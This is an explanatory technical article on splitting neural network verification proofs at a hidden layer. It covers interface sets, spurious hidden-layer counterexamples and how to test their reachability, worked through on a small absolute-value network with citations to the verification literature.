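# False counterexamples at a hidden layer: checking and refining the interface when a neural network proof is split

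## How a proof is split at a hidden layer

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a given range, including untested ones. A typical property is that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph alters the label the network assigns to it. These proofs require a lot of computation as networks grow. One way to reduce the computation is to split the network at a hidden layer and prove something about each part separately. The first proof shows that the earlier part produces only values in a certain set, and the second shows that the later part gives acceptable outputs for every value in that set. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the set. If it is too large, the second proof can fail on values that the earlier part never produces.

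### Networks, properties and verdicts

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple function to the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a switch that is off, with output 0, when the neuron's sum is negative, and otherwise is on and passes the sum along. For any one setting of all the switches, the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to reason about, but the settings change from input to input.

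The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and the numbers that their neurons output are hidden values.

A property has the form "every input in X gives an output satisfying P", where X is the set of permitted inputs and P is a condition on the output. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) builds its survey of the field on this form. In the photograph example, X is every image within a small distance of the original, and P is the condition that the right label scores highest. This form also covers hard limits on a controller's output.

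A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns one of three answers:

- The property holds.
- The property fails. Usually the verifier also returns a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output breaks P.
- Unknown, because the verifier ran out of time, memory or precision.

Many tools use the reverse formulation. *Learning to Split* (2025), for instance, treats verification as a search for an input in X with an undesirable output. "SAT" (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and "UNSAT" means that none exists, so the property holds.

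Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation. All the methods in their survey are sound, but some give up completeness for speed. These methods compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains the exact set of outputs. If the larger set contains only acceptable outputs, then so does the exact set. If the larger set contains an unacceptable output, the property may still hold, because that output may lie outside the exact set. Liu and colleagues point out that a solver can then return "violated" for a property that is true. Splitting a proof moves this problem from the output to the hidden layer where the proof is split.

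### The rule and its proof

Pick a hidden layer and call it the cut. The part of the network up to and including that layer is the prefix N1, and the rest is the suffix N2, so that N(x) = N2(N1(x)). Now pick a set I of hidden values at the cut, the interface set, and prove two statements about it:

- **Prefix obligation:** for every x in X, the hidden value N1(x) lies in I.
- **Suffix obligation:** for every h in I, the output N2(h) satisfies P.

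Together they give the property, in two lines:

For any x in X, h = N1(x) lies in I by the prefix obligation. By the suffix obligation, N2(h), which equals N(x), therefore satisfies P.

That is the whole soundness argument. It asks nothing of I except that both obligations hold, and nothing of the verifiers except that they are sound, so one tool can handle the prefix and a quite different tool the suffix. (A "hidden value" here means the full list of numbers at the cut, one for each neuron, so h is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons.)

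The idea is much older than its use on neural networks. Albarghouthi traces it to Alan Turing's 1949 proof about a program for computing factorials, in which Turing proved a lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas. For systems made of several components, it is usually called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes the simplest version, in which one shows that a component behaves well under some assumption about its surroundings, and then that the surroundings meet the assumption. At a cut, the suffix is the component, the prefix is its surroundings and I is the assumption.

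*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) applied the rule at a hidden layer of a single network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) proves it by induction for a chain of any number of parts. If the values at one cut lie in that cut's interface set, the next part's obligation ensures that the values at the next cut lie in that next cut's interface set. A single cut is enough to show all the problems that arise.

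### When a suitable interface set exists

Two further sets make the situation easier to see. The reachable set R contains the hidden values that the prefix produces from permitted inputs, and nothing else:

R = { N1(x) : x in X }.

The safe set S contains every hidden value from which the suffix gives an acceptable output, whether or not any input produces it:

S = { h : N2(h) satisfies P }.

The prefix obligation is then the statement R ⊆ I, and the suffix obligation is I ⊆ S. A successful split is a set I that fits between the two:

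R ⊆ I ⊆ S.

Such a set exists exactly when the property holds. If some I fits, then R ⊆ S, which means that every hidden value a permitted input produces leads to an acceptable output, so the property holds. Conversely, if the property holds, then R ⊆ S, and R itself can serve as the interface set. A true property can therefore, in principle, still be proved after splitting the network at any layer. If the property is false, some permitted input produces a hidden value outside S, so every I that passes the prefix obligation fails the suffix obligation.

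Choosing I = R is correct but nearly useless. The prefix obligation becomes true by definition, but the suffix obligation becomes the original problem, because checking that every hidden value N1 produces from X is safe requires all of N1 again. Choosing I = S makes the suffix obligation trivial and moves the full problem to the prefix. Saving work requires a set between R and S with a short description, so that the suffix proof can use the description and ignore the prefix's weights. The more room there is between R and S, the cruder the description can be. Păsăreanu and colleagues call finding good assumptions the main challenge of assume-guarantee reasoning in general, and describe it as typically difficult manual work, although learning and refinement techniques have automated some of it.

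### Why anyone splits a proof

One reason to split a proof is to save memory. The fastest verifiers run on graphics processors, which have less memory than ordinary processors, and they need more of it as the network gets deeper. Duong and colleagues measured this for αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the strongest verifiers in the field's annual competition, on a card with 24 gigabytes. They tested ten robustness properties on each of a family of image classifiers that differ mainly in how many copies of a standard block they stack. Both tools returned answers for networks of up to nine blocks, but at twelve blocks both ran out of memory on all ten properties. A proof that treats one part at a time needs only enough memory for the largest part. Duong and colleagues report that their own splitting system, CoVeNN, finished all ten problems even at 36 blocks, although four of its answers were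 "unknown" rather than proofs.

The other reason is the number of on/off cases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* that exact verification is NP-hard and that the number of activation patterns (records of which ReLU neurons are on or off) grows rapidly with network size. In the worst case, a proof about the whole network has to combine every case in the prefix with every case in the suffix, so splitting it into two separate proofs reduces the number of cases from the product of the two counts to their sum.

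Gopinath and colleagues measured how much time a split can save on one of the 45 networks that together implement ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and the property is that it should advise "clear of conflict" for a certain range of distant intruders. Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, takes about 31 minutes to prove this directly. With a cut at the fifth hidden layer, the suffix obligation took five minutes and the prefix obligation two. These seven minutes exclude the search for the interface set, but the decision-tree learner that found it needed only about four and a half minutes for all the layers together, so the split is still faster with that time included. However, this is a single property on a small network, and for two other properties of the same network the researchers found no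 single pattern at a hidden layer that covered all the relevant training inputs. A suffix proof also doesn't depend on X, so it can be reused for any other property with the same condition on the output, which saves time beyond what was measured here.

### Ways to write down an interface set

A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality, such as 2h1 − h2 ≤ 3. In two dimensions, it is everything on one side of a line, and in three dimensions, everything on one side of a plane. Liu and colleagues define a polytope as the intersection of several half-spaces, that is, the set of points that satisfy several linear inequalities at once.

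A box (they call it a hyperrectangle) is the special case in which each inequality mentions only one neuron:

l1 ≤ h1 ≤ u1, l2 ≤ h2 ≤ u2, and so on.

A box needs only 2n numbers for a layer of n neurons, and verifiers already compute such bounds. It also splits the prefix obligation into separate questions about single neurons. Boxes work for activation functions other than ReLU, which is one reason CoVeNN uses them. However, a box cannot express any relation between neurons. For example, it can limit h1 and h2 to at most 1 each, but it cannot express the constraint that the two are never large together.

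An activation pattern at the cut is another short way to describe an interface set. Gopinath and colleagues (2019) use such patterns, writing "h3 is positive" for a neuron that is on and "h7 is zero" for one that is off, and leaving out neurons that don't matter. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), a later tool paper, also allows thresholds other than zero, which turns a pattern into a box with some sides missing. Such a region is convex at the cut (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), but the inputs that lead into it generally form a union of several convex regions.

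Finally, the set I can be a union of boxes or polytopes, which can follow a bent or disconnected reachable set much more closely than one convex piece can. The suffix obligation then requires one proof for each piece. The prefix obligation also gets harder, because one must show that every permitted input lands in at least one of the pieces, and different inputs may land in different ones.

### A network small enough to check by hand

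The following network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

- x lies in [−1, 1]
- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- y = h1 + h2

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. The network is split at the hidden layer, so the prefix maps x to the pair (h1, h2) and the suffix adds h1 and h2 to get y.

| x | h1 | h2 | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
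| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When x is zero or positive, h2 is 0 and the hidden value is (x, 0), which traces the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) as x runs from 0 to 1. When x is negative, h1 is 0 and the hidden value is (0, −x), which traces the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The reachable set R consists of these two segments, which form an L with its corner at the origin.

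On either segment, one of the two numbers is 0 and the other is at most 1, so their sum is at most 1. The network computes the absolute value of x, so y reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, and the property holds with a margin of 0.5. The safe set S is the half-space h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5. The L lies inside S, so a suitable interface set exists.

Suppose a verifier now looks for an interface set with as little computation as possible, by computing a range for each neuron. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. The resulting interface set is the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], with the L along its left and bottom edges. The prefix obligation holds because the square contains every point of the L. Neither range is wider than necessary, since h1 reaches 1 at x = 1 and h2 reaches 1 at x = −1.

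The suffix obligation fails because the square includes the corner (1, 1), where the suffix gives y = 1 + 1 = 2, which is more than 1.5. Every point of the square above the line h1 + h2 = 1.5 breaks the property. These points fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), which covers one eighth of the square's area. The L does not touch this triangle.

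## What makes a hidden-layer counterexample spurious

The corner (1, 1) makes the suffix fail, yet no permitted input produces it. A hidden value h of this kind is a spurious counterexample. It meets three conditions:

- h lies in I, so the suffix obligation covers it.
- h lies outside S, so the suffix gives an unacceptable output there.
- h lies outside R, so no permitted input produces it.

The third condition refers to every input in X, however unnatural, so an image that no camera would ever record still counts. Points of the square in the running example fall into three of the four possible classes:

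| Hidden value | In R? | In S? | y | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | yes | yes | 1 | ordinary value of the network |
| (0.5, 0.5) | no | yes | 1 | harmless slack in the interface set |
| (1, 1) | no | no | 2 | spurious counterexample |
| none here | yes | no | above 1.5 | real violation |

The suffix verifier's query contains N2, I and P but neither N1 nor X, so its answer cannot distinguish the last two rows. If both hidden neurons in the running network computed ReLU(x), each would still range from 0 to 1, so the interface set would be the same square and the suffix query would be unchanged. The proof would still fail at (1, 1), but x = 1 would now produce that point, and the network would output 2, violating the property. Because the suffix proof fails in the same way for the original network, which satisfies the property, the failure shows only that some part of I lies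 outside S.

Showing that one counterexample is spurious doesn't prove the property. Suppose the limit on y in the original network were 0.9 instead of 1.5. The point (1, 1) would still fail and still be unreachable, but the input x = 1 gives y = 1, which exceeds the new limit.

Once the prefix obligation holds, all of R lies in I. The property amounts to R ⊆ S, so it is true exactly when every point of I outside S is spurious. With the limit at 1.5, a proof therefore has to rule out the whole triangle, not just its corner (1, 1).

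### Merged neurons

Papers on neural network verification often use "spurious" for a different kind of false alarm, in which the counterexample is an ordinary network input. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, keep the network whole but verify a smaller one in its place. They build the smaller network to give an output at least as high as the original's on every input, so if the smaller network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original.

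The method shrinks the network by merging neurons in the same layer that affect the output in the same way. Many neurons raise the output through some connections and lower it through others, so the method first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Each copy keeps the neuron's incoming weights, and the outgoing weights are divided among the copies. When two neurons of the same type both raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their weights on each incoming connection and the sum of their weights on each outgoing connection. Taking the larger weight is safe because the incoming values are normally outputs of earlier ReLUs, which are never negative.

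*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The input x lies between 20 and 21, the two hidden neurons are ReLU(10x) and ReLU(x), and the output is three times the first plus four times the second. The output is therefore 34x, which is at most 714, so the property "the output is at most 800" holds. Merging the two hidden neurons gives one neuron with an incoming weight of 10 (the larger of 10 and 1) and an outgoing weight of 7 (3 plus 4), so the smaller network computes 70x. At x = 20 it outputs 1,400, and a verifier reports x = 20 as a counterexample. The original network outputs 680 at x = 20, so the counterexample is spurious.

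One run of the original network exposes this false alarm, because the counterexample is an input. The point (1, 1) in the running example is a pair of hidden-layer values instead. Running the suffix on it only confirms the failure, and the prefix can't be run backward to find an input that produces it.

After a spurious counterexample, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz refine the smaller network by taking one original neuron back out of a merged one. They compare each original neuron with its merged neuron, multiply the difference in each incoming weight by the difference in value on the spurious input, and take out the neuron with the largest product. In their illustration, three neurons with values 1, 4 and 2 share a merged neuron with value 4. Their largest products are 9, 0 and 4, so the neuron with value 1 comes out. If the underlying verifier always finishes, this loop must end, because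 finitely many steps restore the original network, and any counterexample to the original network is real.

They added the method to a verifier called Marabou and compared it with Marabou alone on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per problem. The results were mixed:

| Problems | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time alone | Median time with merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
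| 90 queries on two properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

The medians cover only problems both versions solved. Merging made the typical query much faster, but on the robustness queries it left 88 more unsolved. Repeated refinement may explain some of these. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, warn that with poor choices of what to merge and split, the series of queries can take longer than the original query. Even so, merging as far as the rules allow, down to at most four neurons per layer, almost always beat a more cautious method that stopped merging once the property failed on sampled inputs. Extra spurious counterexamples can be worth accepting when each query is quick to solve.

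Elboher, Cohen and Katz try to reduce the work lost to spurious counterexamples by reusing what the verifier proved before it found one. In their example, the output must not exceed 14. On the input (0, 1), the merged network outputs 16 but the original outputs 9, so this counterexample is spurious. Before finding it, the verifier had proved that no violation occurs while a certain merged neuron is active. After splitting that neuron in two, the verifier can skip every case in which both halves are active.

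Cohen and colleagues adjust the limit instead. In their example, the merged network outputs at least 1,400 and the original at most 714, so the gap between them is at least 686. They can therefore raise the merged network's limit from 800 to 1,486. Its highest output is 70 × 21 = 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement. (In so small an example, the bound of 714 would settle the matter by itself.)

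Another way to shrink a network is much closer to a cut. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, combine merging with "freezing", which replaces a neuron with a constant. If raising the neuron's value raises the output, the constant is the neuron's upper bound. They report that their tool ran 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the earlier merging method.

Freezing both hidden neurons of the example network at their upper bounds of 1 gives a network that outputs 2 for every x, the same output as the suffix gives at (1, 1). Every permitted input is then a counterexample to the frozen network, and running the original network on any of them, say x = 0.5, shows that it is spurious. The frozen network and the square interface set both ignore the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same x. However, the frozen network's false counterexample is an input that can be tested on the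 original network, while the interface set gives only the hidden-layer point (1, 1).

### Loose bounds

Bound propagation, the approach behind verifiers such as αβ-CROWN, keeps the network's structure but replaces its exact arithmetic with looser bounds. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes this for a neuron whose weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The verifier replaces the ReLU with the region below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above a second line through the origin. This region always contains the neuron's real output, but it also contains outputs the neuron never gives.

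Two neurons illustrate the error. One has sums between −4 and 4, and at z = 0 its real output is 0 while the upper line allows 2. The other has sums between −2 and 18, and at z = 8 its real output is 8 while the upper line allows 9. If a network added these two outputs under a limit of 10, the loosened version could reach 11 on an input where the real total is 8. The verifier can again extract a candidate input and run the real network on it, so this false alarm is as easy to expose as one from merging. At (1, 1), by contrast, the suffix really does output 2, and the counterexample is spurious only because the prefix never produces that point.

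Bound propagation with these lines raises no false alarm on the whole example network. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for h1 and (1 − x)/2 for h2. They add up to 1 for every x, so the verifier proves that y is at most 1 without splitting anything. The false alarm at (1, 1) comes from the split, because the box keeps the upper bound of 1 for both h1 and h2 but drops how they depend on x.

Loose bounds can also cause trouble inside a split proof. Suppose the running network had a different suffix:

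y = ReLU(h1 − h2) + ReLU(h2 − h1)

This is the distance between h1 and h2, so it is at most 1 everywhere on the square, and the suffix obligation holds. But a verifier that computes one range per neuron finds that each difference lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU between 0 and 1, and y between 0 and 2, so it can't rule out a violation and may report a hidden value such as (1, 0) as a suspect.

Evaluating the suffix at (1, 0) gives y = 1, so the reported value lies in S and is not a counterexample of any kind. Shrinking the interface set would waste effort here, because the proof needs a more precise analysis of the suffix. Evaluating the suffix once takes little computation, so it makes sense to do it before checking whether any input produces the hidden value.

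### Older forms in circuits and component systems

Circuit designers ran into the same problem decades earlier. After changing a circuit, they need to prove that the new version computes the same function as the old one. Berman and Trevillyan (1989), in *Functional comparison of logic designs for VLSI circuits*, break this proof into easier proofs about smaller circuits by finding internal signals that agree in both versions. A tool can then cut both circuits at these signals and treat each one as a new input, free to be 0 or 1. If the remaining parts agree for every setting of these inputs, the circuits are equivalent. If they disagree for some setting, the result is inconclusive, because the earlier logic may never produce that setting. Engineers call this result a false negative when the circuits are equivalent.

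For example, suppose two circuits with inputs a and b both compute the internal signals p = (a and b) and q = (a or b). One circuit outputs 1 when p and q differ, and the other outputs 1 when q is 1 and p is 0. If p and q are treated as free variables, the outputs disagree only when p = 1 and q = 0. But p is 1 only when a and b are both 1, and then q is 1 as well. As with the corner (1, 1) in the running network, each signal can take its value in this pair, but no input produces both values together.

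*Using model checking to prove constraints of combinational equivalence checking* describes the same problem in industrial circuit checking. The cuts fall at state points, where a circuit holds a value between steps, and the checking tool tries every combination of 0s and 1s at those points. Earlier logic usually rules out some of these combinations, and a tool that ignores these constraints can report what the paper calls a "false non-equivalence".

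Assume-guarantee reasoning has its own test for spurious counterexamples. In the version based on abstraction refinement, a tool starts with a coarse description of what a component's surroundings can do and checks the component against it. If the tool finds a sequence of events that leads to a failure, it checks whether the real surroundings can carry out that sequence. If so, the error is real. Otherwise, the tool tightens the description to exclude the sequence and tries again. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that automated methods of building assumptions began with finite-state automata and later spread to probabilistic and hybrid systems.

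Systems that run step by step also have a counterpart to the interface set, the inductive invariant, which Dardik and Kang (2025) work with in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. An inductive invariant must hold in every reachable state and imply safety, which matches the two demands on I. It must also be closed, meaning that a step from any state that satisfies it leads to another such state. An interface set doesn't need to be closed, because a feed-forward network passes through the cut only once.

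### What changes with real-valued layers

The same reasoning applies to hidden layers as to circuits and components. Cutting a system removes some of the constraints that the earlier part places on the values at the cut. A proof that succeeds without those constraints also holds for the whole system. If the proof fails, the next step is to check whether the earlier part can produce the values where it fails.

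However, a circuit has only finitely many settings to exclude. With two signals, p and q, there are four, and excluding the single spurious one completes the proof. With n signals there are 2^n, which may be far too many in practice, but a loop that excludes one setting at a time must eventually stop. The triangle in the running example, by contrast, contains infinitely many spurious counterexamples. Excluding (1, 1) leaves (1, 0.99), and excluding that leaves (1, 0.98), so refinement at a hidden layer has to remove whole regions.

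Replaying a counterexample is also harder than it is for automata. An automaton's counterexample is a sequence of events that we can run on the other component in order, but a hidden value is only the prefix's output. ReLU turns every negative sum into 0, so in general we can't recover the input by running the layers backwards. We have to search X for an input that produces the hidden value, or prove that none exists.

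Real numbers have one advantage over 0s and 1s, because a proof can use the distance between hidden values. In the example network, y is at most 1 on the L-shaped reachable set, and a counterexample needs y above 1.5. Since y is the sum of h1 and h2, a failing point must differ from every reachable point by more than 0.25 in at least one of the two neurons. An interface set therefore proves the property if it contains the L and each of its points is within 0.25 of some point on the L in both neurons. If the limit on y were 1 instead of 1.5, this tolerance would be zero.

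## Checking whether any input produces the hidden values

Once the suffix proof has failed at a hidden value h and running the suffix has confirmed the bad output, the next step is to check whether h lies in R. The most direct test is a point check, which looks for an input x in X with N1(x) = h. If such an x exists, it is a real counterexample and the property is false; otherwise, h is spurious.

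*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes this check as part of a tool called DLV, which changes hidden neurons' values in small steps and looks for a change in the network's label. A hidden value that changes the label isn't yet a counterexample, because the inputs that produce it may all lie outside the permitted region, or no input may produce it. DLV therefore uses an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution) to map the hidden value back towards the input. If the solver finds nothing to map it to, DLV discards the value.

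### How hard a point check is

For a prefix with a single ReLU layer, the check is easy. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, study the same problem for networks that generate images, where the aim is to find the input behind a given picture. A neuron with a positive value must be on, so its weighted sum equals that value. A neuron with value 0 must have a sum of 0 or less. For a neuron i with weights wi and bias bi, this gives:

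- wi · x + bi = hi, if hi is positive
- wi · x + bi ≤ 0, if hi is 0

If X is a box or a polytope, its bounds are linear inequalities too. Every constraint in the check is then linear in the unknowns, so the check is a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

In a deeper prefix, h fixes which neurons are on, but only for the last layer before the cut. The earlier layers could have any pattern, which makes the problem hard. Lei and colleagues prove that deciding whether a four-layer ReLU network can produce a given output is NP-complete, even when the output is only two numbers. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Lei and colleagues' theorem allows any real numbers as inputs, whereas a verification problem usually bounds them. *MixCon* (2020) covers inputs between −1 and 1. It shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover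 them even approximately from the output of a two-layer ReLU network, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe is false.

These are worst-case results, and all the difficulty comes from the on/off cases. If we fix the activation pattern of the entire prefix, N1 becomes a linear function plus a constant. The conditions for the pattern are also linear, since each active neuron needs a sum of at least 0 and each inactive neuron needs a sum of at most 0. One linear program is therefore enough to check that pattern. With k undecided neurons there may be 2^k patterns, although a good solver can rule out many of them at once.

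The running example has two patterns to try for the point (1, 1):

- **h1 on, h2 off.** This requires x ≥ 0, and the prefix gives (x, 0). To equal (1, 1), it would need x = 1 and 0 = 1.
- **h1 off, h2 on.** This requires x ≤ 0, and the prefix gives (0, −x). It would need 0 = 1 and −x = 1.

Neither linear program has a solution. The two neurons can both be on, or both be off, only at x = 0, where their values are (0, 0), so (1, 1) is unreachable. The single-layer rule gives the same result in one step, because both values are positive and so x and −x would both have to equal 1.

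It is tempting to avoid the 2^k patterns by inverting a deep prefix one layer at a time, which is how Huang and colleagues describe their mapping. But many different values in one layer can lead to the same values in the next. If the solver picks one of them and then gets stuck a layer earlier, another choice might still have led to an input. A dead end proves that h is unreachable only if the solver has covered all the choices, or if there was only one. (The images that Huang and colleagues publish are mapped back from the first hidden layer, so this problem doesn't affect them.)

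In some networks, only one set of values at the previous layer can produce a given output. Lei and colleagues show that if the weights are random draws from a normal distribution and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before, then with high probability the neurons that are on give enough equations to determine the previous layer's values exactly. If some input produces the output, solving one linear system per layer recovers that input. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, which are not random draws, but a solver can test whether the equations have a unique solution for a particular h. Leaky ReLUs multiply negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, so they lose no information, and each layer has at most one preimage as long as its weight matrix has full column rank.

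### Why rejecting one point proves little

Learning that no input produces a particular hidden point is usually uninformative, even when the check is quick. For any one activation pattern, the prefix is a linear function plus a constant, so it maps an n-dimensional input set to a flat piece with at most n dimensions. R is a union of finitely many such pieces. If the cut has more than n neurons, each piece has zero volume in the space of hidden values, and so does R. A box around R usually has nonzero volume, so almost every point in it is unreachable.

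The L in the running example has zero area because one input feeds two hidden neurons. Image classifiers can have a much larger gap between the number of inputs and the number of hidden neurons. The handwritten digits that Huang and colleagues use have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and their network's first layer has 21,632 neurons. The layer's reachable set therefore has at most 784 dimensions in a 21,632-dimensional space, so a verifier that chooses a failing point without considering the prefix will almost never choose a reachable one.

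Such a point can still be extremely close to a reachable one. Suppose the limit on y in the running example is 0.9, so the property is false, and the suffix verifier returns (1, 0.001), where y = 1.001. The point check correctly rejects this point, because h1 and h2 are never both positive and so no input produces it. However, the input x = 1 produces (1, 0), only 0.001 away, where y = 1 also exceeds the limit, and checking the first point does not reveal this real violation.

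If the cut has no more neurons than the input has dimensions, R can have volume and a negative answer may be more informative, though it still rules out only one point.

### Allowing for rounding

An exact check is also sensitive to rounding errors. Verifiers compute with rounded numbers, so the h they return may differ slightly from the intended value. An error of one billionth in h2 is enough to turn the reachable point (1, 0) into an unreachable one.

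The usual remedy is a tolerance ε, so that each neuron only has to come within ε of its value in h. For a single layer without biases, Lei and colleagues give the constraints:

- hi − ε ≤ wi · x ≤ hi + ε, if hi is greater than ε
- wi · x ≤ hi + ε, if hi is at most ε

This is still a linear program, and its solutions are exactly the inputs whose hidden values are within ε of h at every neuron. For h = (1, 0.001) and ε = 0.001, x = 1 is now a solution, and running the network on it shows the violation.

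With a tolerance of ε, a positive answer is weaker because it gives an input whose hidden values are only near h. The network's output on that input may be acceptable, so the whole network has to be run on it before it can be called a counterexample. A negative answer is stronger than it would be without the tolerance, since it shows that no input produces any value in the box extending ε from h in each direction.

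For (1, 1), any tolerance ε below 1 requires both 1 − ε ≤ x and 1 − ε ≤ −x. Adding these gives 2 − 2ε ≤ 0, which is impossible. A single check with ε = 0.6 rules out the square from 0.4 to 1.6 in both neurons, including the whole failing triangle. Choosing ε is difficult. Lei and colleagues start with a small value and multiply it by a constant factor until the program has a solution, which also gives a rough measure of how far h is from the reachable set. In a deep prefix, though, each attempt may be as hard as the original point check.

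Tolerances don't remove rounding errors inside the solver. If the solver returns an input, running the network on it shows whether it is a real counterexample, but a report that no input exists can't be checked this way. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that neither their verifier, VeriNet, nor Marabou is sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic. They knew of no published case where this had caused a problem in robustness verification. In a refinement loop, a wrong report that no input exists could remove a reachable value from the interface set, so the loop should prove the prefix obligation again for the new set.

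### Searching for a real counterexample

A failed suffix proof is sometimes a sign that the property is false. A quick search can look for a real counterexample before a solver spends hours proving that h is unreachable. The search looks for the permitted input whose hidden value is closest to h, by minimising the squared distance

‖N1(x) − h‖²

over all x in X, and then runs the whole network on that input. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) states the general inversion problem in the same form, as finding the closest point that a network can produce. In practice, one would use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes x a little in the direction that reduces the distance and moves it back into X if it leaves.

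For h = (1, 1) in the running example, the squared distance is (x − 1)² + 1 when x is zero or positive, and (x + 1)² + 1 when x is negative. It is 2 at x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 1 at x = 1 and x = −1. The network outputs y = 1 at both minima, which is below the limit of 1.5, so the search finds no counterexample. If the limit were 0.9, the search would end at the same inputs and find a real violation, even though (1, 1) is unreachable.

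A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that the property holds. With the limit still at 0.9, suppose the suffix verifier returns (0.5, 0.5), where y = 1. The closest reachable points are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which come from x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. The network outputs 0.5 at both, which is safe, but x = 1 still violates the property. Even a perfect minimisation misses this violation, because the closest reachable points don't give the largest output. Gradient descent can also get stuck before it reaches the minimum because, as Lei and colleagues point out, the distance isn't convex even for a single ReLU layer. They report that inverting a generator for a single handwritten digit took several minutes on average and could need several restarts.

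A second stage could find the missed violation. Starting from x = 0.5, the search can stop minimising the distance to h and start increasing y, which leads directly to x = 1. VeriNet uses a similar search, but it verifies the network whole and so starts with an input. It first computes linear bounds on the network's outputs. For each wrong label, it then uses a linear program to look for an input on which these bounds would allow that label to win, and runs the real network on the result. If the network gives the right label, the solution is spurious, and VeriNet starts gradient descent from it to reduce the right label's score minus the wrong label's score. If the descent finds no violation, VeriNet splits the problem into cases at a hidden neuron and starts again on each.

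Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify, an earlier verifier that also used linear bounds and case splits, on three fully connected networks for handwritten digits. Of the problems they counted, 810 were safe, 453 were unsafe, and 81 timed out in both tools. VeriNet found each of the 453 counterexamples in less than a second and needed a case split for only one of them, whereas Neurify ran for an hour without an answer on several. Almost all of the speed-up on unsafe problems therefore came from the search. Some of the 81 unsolved problems may also be unsafe, so we can't tell from these results how often the search misses a counterexample. A split proof would also have to find its starting input by minimising the distance to h, which VeriNet doesn't have to do.

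### Testing a region of failing values

Ruling out every failing point in I at once means solving the original problem for the whole network. The query would look for an x in X for which N1(x) lies in I but outside S. The prefix obligation already guarantees that N1(x) lies in I, so this is a search for an x in X whose output violates P.

We can derive a smaller query by fixing the suffix's activation pattern instead of the prefix's. Running the suffix on h shows which of its neurons are on and which are off. Among hidden values with that same pattern, the suffix is a linear function plus a constant. Now let Q be the set of hidden values h′ that satisfy three conditions:

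- h′ lies in I.
- Every suffix neuron is on or off as it was for h.
- The output of the suffix violates P.

If I is a box or a polytope and a violation means that one linear limit is exceeded, every condition is a linear inequality in h′, so Q is a polytope. If a violation can take several forms, such as several wrong labels, Q covers the one that occurs at h. The remaining query is whether some x in X has N1(x) in Q. It contains the prefix and a list of inequalities, but none of the suffix's ReLUs.

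If such an x exists, its output violates P, so x is a real counterexample. If not, no input produces any point in Q, so we can remove all of Q from the interface set.

The running example's suffix has no ReLUs, so its only pattern covers the entire failing triangle. To see more than one region, change the suffix to

y = h1 + h2 + ¼ ReLU(h1 − h2)

and keep the limit at 1.5. The property still holds, because y is at most 1.25 at x = 1 and at most 1 for negative x. Suppose the suffix verifier returns (1, 0.8), where y = 1.85. The suffix's ReLU is on there, which means that h1 ≥ h2, and y = 1.25h1 + 0.75h2. The polytope Q is the part of the square where h1 ≥ h2 and 1.25h1 + 0.75h2 is above 1.5, a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 1/3).

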